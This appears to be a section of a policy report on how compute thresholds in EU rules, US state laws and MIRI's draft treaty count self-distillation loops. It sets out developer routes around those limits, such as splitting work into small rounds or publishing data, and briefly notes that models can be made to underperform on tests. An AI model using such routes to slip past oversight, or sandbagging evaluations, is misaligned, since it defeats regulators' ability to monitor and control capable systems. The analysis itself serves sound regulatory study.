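The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training. In a recital (part of the Act's introductory text), lawmakers included pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. Several specific rules matter for self-distillation:

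- A model that starts from existing weights takes on the compute that trained them.
- Generating private synthetic data counts, including the attempts that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count.
- Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
- Training a parent model for distillation does not count, even if the parent and the student are the same model.

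Under these rules, the count is 9.8 × 10²³ for the model with carried-over weights after five rounds and 7.7 × 10²³ for each fresh student.

The exemption for parents seems to conflict with the rule on weights when a model learns from its own output. Under the rule on weights, the model's earlier training counts because it produced the current weights, but the exemption would exclude that training because it also produced the teacher. The natural reading is that the earlier training counts once, as part of the weights. A student trained from scratch shares no weights with its parent, so none of the parent's training counts.

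DeepSeek's R1 learned from R1-Zero's output but started from V3-Base's weights rather than R1-Zero's. If the Commission treated that as distillation, R1's count would omit the training of R1-Zero, which produced most of the gain in reasoning. R1's total would hardly change, because training R1-Zero used only about 4% as much compute as pre-training V3.

The rule on discarded samples has a much larger effect when a loop works on hard problems. If the verifier in the example kept one attempt in a hundred instead of one in ten, the model would have to generate 10 trillion tokens per round to get the same amount of training data. That would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the next generation's count to 1.13 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one round, whether or not its weights carried over.

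A developer could avoid counting the compute used to generate attempts by publishing the selected ones. The model with carried-over weights would then pass 10²⁴ in the 24th round instead of the sixth, but competitors could train on the same data.

The European Commission also leaves out failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. A rejected attempt therefore counts if it belongs to a useful batch, but not if the developer abandons the whole batch as a failed experiment. Estimates may be off by up to 30%. At 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP, that margin exceeds the compute used in five rounds of the loop, so nobody could tell from such an estimate exactly when the model crossed a threshold.

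### How much legal force the guidelines have

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

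The counting rules seem to be unchanged since July 2025. The Commission's page still offered the original guidelines in May 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect two months later. The main changes listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, don't concern compute.

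The example lineage would need 179 rounds with carried-over weights to cross the Act's actual threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fresh student of this size would never cross it. However, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A separate rule applies when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission, the modifying company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and one round takes 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. Five companies could each run one round on the previous company's model, and each would stay far below a third.

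### Does the data depend on the model?

Erben and colleagues proposed a different way of counting in their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They were among the outside experts whose advice the Commission drew on for its guidelines. In their framework, a computation counts if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
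2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

Erben and colleagues would leave reusable synthetic data out of the compute count, comparing it to an ordinary dataset that a developer can store and use to train other models. They would count AlphaGo Zero's self-play because its games reflected the network's strengths and weaknesses at that moment. They argue that positions from those games would lose much of their value for training a different network.

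That argument is open to doubt. Silver and colleagues compared four network designs by training a network of each design on games from an earlier run, so the games were evidently still useful for training networks that had not played them.

The distinction is harder to apply to language models. Erben and colleagues consider Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers collected answers from several models, including Tülu itself, had another model rate them, and then trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues treat all the answers as reusable, even Tülu's own. They would count only the compute used for the training step and for calculating the probabilities that an earlier version of the model assigned to the answers. Together these took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training.

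In a self-distillation loop, the current model produces its own training data, as in AlphaGo Zero, but the data is text that other models could learn from, as with Tülu. The study's sample guidance counts reinforcement learning loops in which a model's outputs determine its later training data, but excludes the generation of reusable synthetic data. A developer who alternates between sampling in large batches and fine-tuning could therefore claim an exemption that reinforcement learning would not get. Both methods run the same basic cycle, so this difference in treatment has little to do with how capable the model becomes.

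Leaving synthetic data out of the compute count has practical reasons behind it. One developer might generate 10 answers to get a good one and another might generate 100, so the same training example can represent very different amounts of compute. Outsiders may also struggle to tell which model wrote a dataset, or whether people wrote it. And Erben and colleagues want companies that generate data themselves to be treated the same as those that buy it. But they acknowledge that the Act's recital names synthetic data generation. The Commission followed the recital on this point instead of their recommendation.

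They also exclude the training of models that only generate data. They argue that even with full access to every developer's records, nobody could work out how much of a teacher's training compute to assign to the improvement it caused in a student. This is a strong objection to adding a fixed share of the parent's compute to each child, but a weaker objection to adding up all the compute in a lineage, because that total does not depend on how much each stage contributed.

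### Small rounds and combined models

To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. If generation counts as training compute, this exception would cover generation for the first four rounds of the example with carried-over weights. Generation makes up 17% of the total after the fourth round and just over 20% after the fifth. If the developer left generation out until then, the recorded total would jump from 7.7 × 10²³ to 9.8 × 10²³ in a single round.

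They would also require two estimates of training compute, one from chip use and one from the number of parameters and tokens. A large mismatch could reveal missing compute, but the mismatch in this example is probably too small to do so. After five rounds, the estimate from chip use would be 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP if it included sampling, and the estimate from parameters and tokens would be 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP for training alone. The first is 1.26 times the second, and Erben and colleagues found that the two methods typically differ by a factor of about 1.4.

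Their recommendation for a model built from several trained models depends on how the developer combines them. They recommend counting any shared base model once and adding the compute spent on specialising each version if the models are merged into a single new set of parameters. They would also add up the compute of models trained separately for text, images or sound and then fused. But they would count only the compute of the largest model if the developer uses existing parameters as a starting point, for instance for a mixture of experts. They reason that the result mostly draws on existing abilities. Ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combined this way would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁶. The Commission's guidelines instead include the compute behind all the combined weights.

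Because this maximum rule covers models that start from existing parameters, a literal reading might let a developer treat each generation as a new model built on the last one and count only the larger of the two training runs. The example model's count would then stay at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP through every later generation. Erben and colleagues almost certainly do not intend this, since they count every direct update to the final model's parameters. They acknowledge that developers could use the maximum rule to hide compute, and suggest reconsidering it if that happens.

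### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The compute used to train an earlier model therefore counts toward any model the developer builds from its weights, as in Europe. The definition does not mention synthetic data. Sampling during reinforcement learning is arguably part of the reinforcement learning and so would count, but sampling a batch for later fine-tuning might not. If it does not, the example model would reach 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP after five rounds and would need more than 8,000 rounds to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶.

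The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor and the legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

Even the 2025 wording would not have covered a capped lineage. The parent had to be a frontier model already, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and no model in a capped lineage would qualify. The bill also defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, but the students in the example are the same size as their parents.

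### What counts as a run in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI applies its compute limit to training runs rather than models. They define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". They say the limit is on total training FLOP, but give no rule for adding a run's compute to that of the earlier runs that produced its starting weights.

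On a literal reading, each round with carried-over weights is a new run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, slightly above the monitoring threshold, so the developer would need the inspectors' approval. If the developer halved the training data in each round, a run would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the developer would not have to report it. Generating the attempts might not count, because the monitors begin by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and a separate sampling stage would look like running an existing model.

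The reference to self-play supports a stricter reading. Self-play alternates between generating games and learning from them, so an inspector could treat all five rounds as a single run and count the compute used to generate data. That run would take 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, over the draft's 10²³ limit on post-training. Even two rounds would exceed the limit, at 1.04 × 10²³. Scher and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that predate the treaty, but its wording covers any run after pre-training.

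The definitions also make it harder to split pre-training into several legal runs. They define pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, before any specialised training. An inspector could reasonably treat ten consecutive runs on general text as one pre-training run. Otherwise, every run after the first would count as post-training, which has a lower compute cap. A developer who had already used 10²⁴ FLOP and wanted to add nine times as much would then need 90 further runs instead of nine.

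Inspectors could check a run's techniques as well as its compute count. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft includes data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. The treaty's technical body could therefore keep self-distillation off the list, but this would not affect rounds small enough to escape monitoring.

### What each rule records

The table applies each rule to the example after five rounds. "Separate runs" and "one run" are the two readings of MIRI's draft. The figures for "separate runs" cover only the latest run.

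| Rule | Carried-over weights | Fresh students |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, private data | 9.8 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| European Commission, published data | 7.8 × 10²³ | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| Erben and colleagues, if attempts depend on the model's state | 9.8 × 10²³ | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| Erben and colleagues, if attempts are reusable | 7.8 × 10²³ | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| California, without sampling | 7.8 × 10²³ | 7.3 × 10²³ |
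| MIRI's draft, separate runs | 1.2 × 10²² | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| MIRI's draft, one run | 2.6 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| All compute used by the lineage | 9.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

The Commission's rule counts all the compute a lineage used if weights are carried over between generations and the data stays private. When each student is trained from scratch, only the reading of MIRI's draft that treats the whole loop as one run comes close to the full amount. That reading has some basis in practice, because Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a new network for their Hex program in each round of what was clearly a single self-play loop. But the draft refers to optimising "an AI's parameters", and a developer could argue that each student is a different AI.

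A fresh student's compute count under the Commission's rule also depends on how much old synthetic data the developer keeps. The table assumes that each student trains only on its parent's attempts. If the fifth student instead trained on the selected attempts from all five rounds, training on those 6.5 trillion tokens would take 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the five batches would add 2 × 10²³. The total would be 9.8 × 10²³, the same as for carried-over weights, and in both cases the count would pass 10²⁴ in the sixth round.

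Accumulating data in this way helps prevent model collapse, so the Commission's rule makes one of the safer ways to build a lineage more likely to exceed the threshold. But a developer can instead keep the 6 trillion original tokens and replace the synthetic batch each generation. Synthetic text would then make up less than 2% of the training data, and the analysis by Bertrand and colleagues suggests that a small enough share avoids collapse. Every student in that lineage would have the same count, 7.7 × 10²³, however many generations came before it.

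## Would a cumulative limit stop the climb?

A per-run cap doesn't limit a lineage's total compute, so a legislator could try capping the total. In the 20-billion-parameter lineage from the previous section, the first model takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and each round with carried-over weights adds 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, mostly for generating attempts.

### Counting the weights and the teacher

The simplest cumulative limit counts all the compute behind the weights a model starts from, including the sampling. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer of the example model would have to stop before the sixth round, because that round would bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the limit would not stop the developer from training fresh students, which inherit no weights and count as only 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP each.

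A rule could cover self-distillation loops by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's, which the European Commission's guidelines expressly exclude. The second generation would then count as 7.2 × 10²³ plus 7.7 × 10²³, or 1.49 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would be illegal. If the rule included every ancestor's compute, a third generation would count as 2.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer who wanted to train ten generations of students from scratch would have to fit them all into one allowance, with 10²³ FLOP for each. Under the guideline of 20 training tokens per parameter, and ignoring the compute used for sampling, each student could have about 29 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion for a single run that used the whole allowance. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with weaker pre-training were also weaker after reinforcement learning, so ten small generations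 would probably be a poor substitute for one large run. Counting the teacher's training compute is therefore an effective limit on lineages that retrain from scratch.

### The side effects of a sum

A cumulative cap also restricts developers who have no self-distillation loop. Suppose the developer of the example model updates it every month with 0.1 trillion tokens of recent text, using 1.2 × 10²² FLOP each time. The allowance runs out after 23 updates, or just under two years. After that, the developer could not lawfully retrain the model, even to remove a dangerous behaviour.

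Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption for safety training because regulators often cannot tell it from capability training, and some safety techniques also make models more capable. They also expect some developers to move towards continuous training, with no clear start or end. The law would then have to say when an updated model counts as a new one and gets a fresh allowance.

A cumulative limit would also be hard to apply to models that predate it. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cumulative cap of 10²⁴ would forbid a university laboratory from making even a tiny adjustment to it. The rule would have to exclude compute used before it took effect, or treat old models separately.

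Adding teachers' compute to a student's total can also count the same compute several times. Suppose each generation uses one unit of compute and is distilled from the two generations before it. If a student's total is its own compute plus its teachers' totals, the fifth generation counts as 12 units, although the lineage used only five. A register that lists every training run once would fix this by letting regulators add up the distinct runs in a model's ancestry.

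A register would not solve the problem of popular teachers. A small model trained with 10²² FLOP on a few examples from DeepSeek-R1 would inherit compute equal to four times the cap. A rule could exclude teachers that supplied only a small share of the data, but a small share can matter a lot. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of the gain that one model seemed to make by itself.

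Developers may not even know which models were the teachers. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models on preferences between answers. Its creators used 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed training compute. Even an honest developer who used that dataset could not calculate the full cumulative training compute. Weights carried over from an earlier model are easier to check, because an inspector with access to both models can compare their parameters.

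### Cheap rounds

A cumulative limit has a weakness even if the sum counts everything correctly. After its first training, the example model has 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP left under the cap, and the number of rounds that fit into that remainder depends on how much compute each one uses.

| Compute per round | Rounds that fit into 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, as in the example | 5 |
| 10²² FLOP | 28 |
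| 10²¹ FLOP | 280 |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the upper estimate for a MedQA round in the HSIR study | About 11,700 |

A round of 10²¹ FLOP is enough to produce about 190,000 checked solutions and train on them, if the model writes ten attempts of 10,000 tokens for every one it keeps.

A cumulative cap therefore limits compute-heavy loops but lets low-compute loops run until they plateau. Most of the language-model loops with published scores for every round had slowed or stopped within five rounds, so allowing them 280 rounds would have made little difference. The cap would be most needed for a low-compute loop that kept improving, but it restricts such loops the least. AlphaGo Zero's whole 40-day run, for example, used roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of a 10²⁴ allowance.

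Lowering the cap does not fix this, because the first training run takes up most of the total. With a cap of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, the example developer could run only one of the high-compute rounds but still 80 of the low-compute ones.

### A separate cap on post-training

Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. This would have blocked the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. One round of the example lineage would stay under the limit, whether or not the sampling is counted. If the limit applies to each run separately, it leaves the same gap as the main cap.

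A legislator could turn the per-run cap into a running total for each pre-trained model. The example lineage would then exceed the limit in its second round, and the number of low-compute rounds would fall from 280 to 100. The total for old models would start at zero, so small adjustments to them would stay legal. Regulators would still have to trace weights from one version to the next, but not the authorship of text.

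The main objection is that small amounts of post-training can have large effects. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which used about 2% of its original training compute. They warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers could keep improving old base models with so little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign that this had happened, since the compute used to train leading models was still growing four- to five-fold a year. Thresholds low enough to catch such small amounts of post-training would cover more models than regulators could handle, and would not be a reliable way to identify the most capable ones.

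### A limit on total chip use

A regulator could also limit the total computation a developer uses for all purposes. This would cover sampling, discarded attempts and fresh students, and the regulator wouldn't need to trace which models descended from which. The example lineage with fresh students would use 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in five rounds, all of which would count toward the limit.

The closest published proposal concerns export controls rather than training caps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of the total FLOP that cloud companies supply to each customer. The companies would calculate it from their records as

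FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Companies would report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses chip exports, or to accredited auditors. The government could then enforce a licence condition that limits how much computation a company provides to recipients outside the United States.

Such a limit would be a very blunt way to stop self-distillation, because it would also count the compute used to serve customers. The example model uses 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write one token, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for 25 trillion tokens. A service that wrote 100 billion tokens a day would reach that total in 250 days without training anything. Exempting text written for customers would help, but auditors would then have to check that none of it was used as training data.

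### Reports and checkpoints

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines advance reports of runs above 10²² FLOP with access to checkpoints (saved copies of the model), which the treaty's technical body could request during the run and at the end. If the body saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause the run or a whole class of runs. Pausing a class matters for self-distillation because one order could stop every further round.

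The advance report has to include all the training data. In a loop that alternates sampling with fine-tuning, the data for the next round does not exist until the current model writes it, so the developer would have to file a new report before each round. Inspectors would see every generation and could measure whether the gains were shrinking. The wait for approval would also slow the loop. Reinforcement learning fits this procedure less well because the model writes its data during the run. Inspectors would have to approve the problems and the checking method instead of the data.

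The reporting threshold misses small rounds just as the caps do, because a round of 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the threshold. A cumulative rule looks more useful here. The law could require a report whenever a model's post-training since its last report adds up to 10²² FLOP, so the 280 small rounds would produce 28 reports. Uncertainty in lineage counting would do much less harm, because a mistake in the sum would lead to some paperwork for the developer rather than the loss of the right to update a product. The burden would fall on the inspectors, who would have to review many routine updates to find the few that mattered.

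### Restrictions on new algorithms

A more efficient method of self-distillation would weaken every limit based on FLOP. Scher and colleagues name innovations that make "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" as a major risk to their treaty, partly because such innovations could arrive with little warning. They cite the transformer as an example of a sudden advance, with an estimate that it alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

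MIRI's draft agreement therefore restricts research into more capable or more efficient training of general-purpose AI. MIRI says the list of approved techniques for monitored runs would probably let developers keep using algorithms that predate the agreement, while inspectors would treat newer ones as evidence of illegal research.

That could stop future improvements to self-distillation, but basic methods such as expert iteration and STaR are already public, so the technical body would have to exclude them deliberately.

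The exemption for narrow research is another problem. The draft allows work on specific applications, such as scientific discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. Many self-distillation loops look narrow because their verifiers work only in one field, but the skills a model learns can transfer to other fields. Absolute Zero trained its models only on programming tasks, yet one gained 15 points on mathematics tests. A regulator could not tell from a loop's subject alone whether the exemption should apply.

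Restrictions on research also have serious political and social drawbacks. Scher and colleagues call them "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend them only as necessary to prevent superintelligence. They would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, and they think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

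### Capability tests

If regulators tested each generation directly, they would not need to know how much compute went into it. MIRI explains that under the draft treaty, the technical body may test new models in secure conditions to decide whether to change the thresholds. The European Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. For a self-distillation loop, a regulator could go further and require a review before the next round whenever a model exceeded a set score.

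When a loop moves in small steps, testing each generation gives some warning about the next. This weakens the usual objection that tests come too late because, as MIRI argues, a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Testers can also roughly predict the next generation's performance by giving the current model extra computation. OptProver's starting model, given 32 searches per theorem, scored close to what the trained model later scored with one. A loop with large steps, such as DeepSeek's from V3-Base to R1-Zero, would give much less warning.

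Tests can also miss an ability a model has. Erben and colleagues point out that scores depend on how testers phrase the questions, that most tests cover narrow fields, and that developers can make a model underperform on purpose. They suggest using a combination of varied tests alongside compute. In a loop, testers would also have to test fields the model wasn't trained on, since a mathematics score is weak evidence of whether the model has become better at biology or at attacking computer systems.

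### What inspectors could verify

Most of these limits need a way to check how developers used their chips. The main method is compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator can explain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors rerun parts of the declared work to confirm it, then add up the confirmed amounts. If the remaining capacity is too small for an illegal run, the operator has shown that none took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which operators prove what each job was without revealing its contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using sensors outside the chips to estimate how long the chips were active.

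The totals will never match perfectly. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Small gaps are harmless when inspectors are looking for one huge run, but repeated small runs could fit inside them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed performs about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If its operator can explain 99% of that, the missing 1% would take 234 days to add up to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would cover four rounds of 10²¹ FLOP every day.

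Inspectors also need to know what happened to the text that a model wrote. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest using slow cables to prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. But in the example lineage with carried-over weights, generating attempts makes up 77% of each round, and chips with slow connections could do all of it. Inspectors who looked only for training would see just the remaining 23%. To find the loop, they would have to compare the data in each reported run with the output of earlier models.

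Outside the monitored data centres, the draft relies on training being slow. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A run that long would be unprecedented, and someone might notice it, but MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably find clusters this small. The delay is also much less protection against repeated improvement of an old model than against training a new one. The same cluster would use the full post-training allowance of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and would finish a round of 10²¹ in less than a day. One reader who replied to MIRI's explanation thought that even 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, and argued that if so, enforcement would be too impractical for a plan to depend on.

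Regulators could also look for models that are unusually strong for their declared compute. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores and investigating the outliers. This suits self-distillation because a loop that climbed far on little declared compute would produce such an outlier, whether or not inspectors had seen the individual rounds. Better algorithms, better data or a stronger outside teacher would produce one too, as the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 apparently did. An outlier would therefore justify asking for the developer's records, but would not prove that they had broken a rule.
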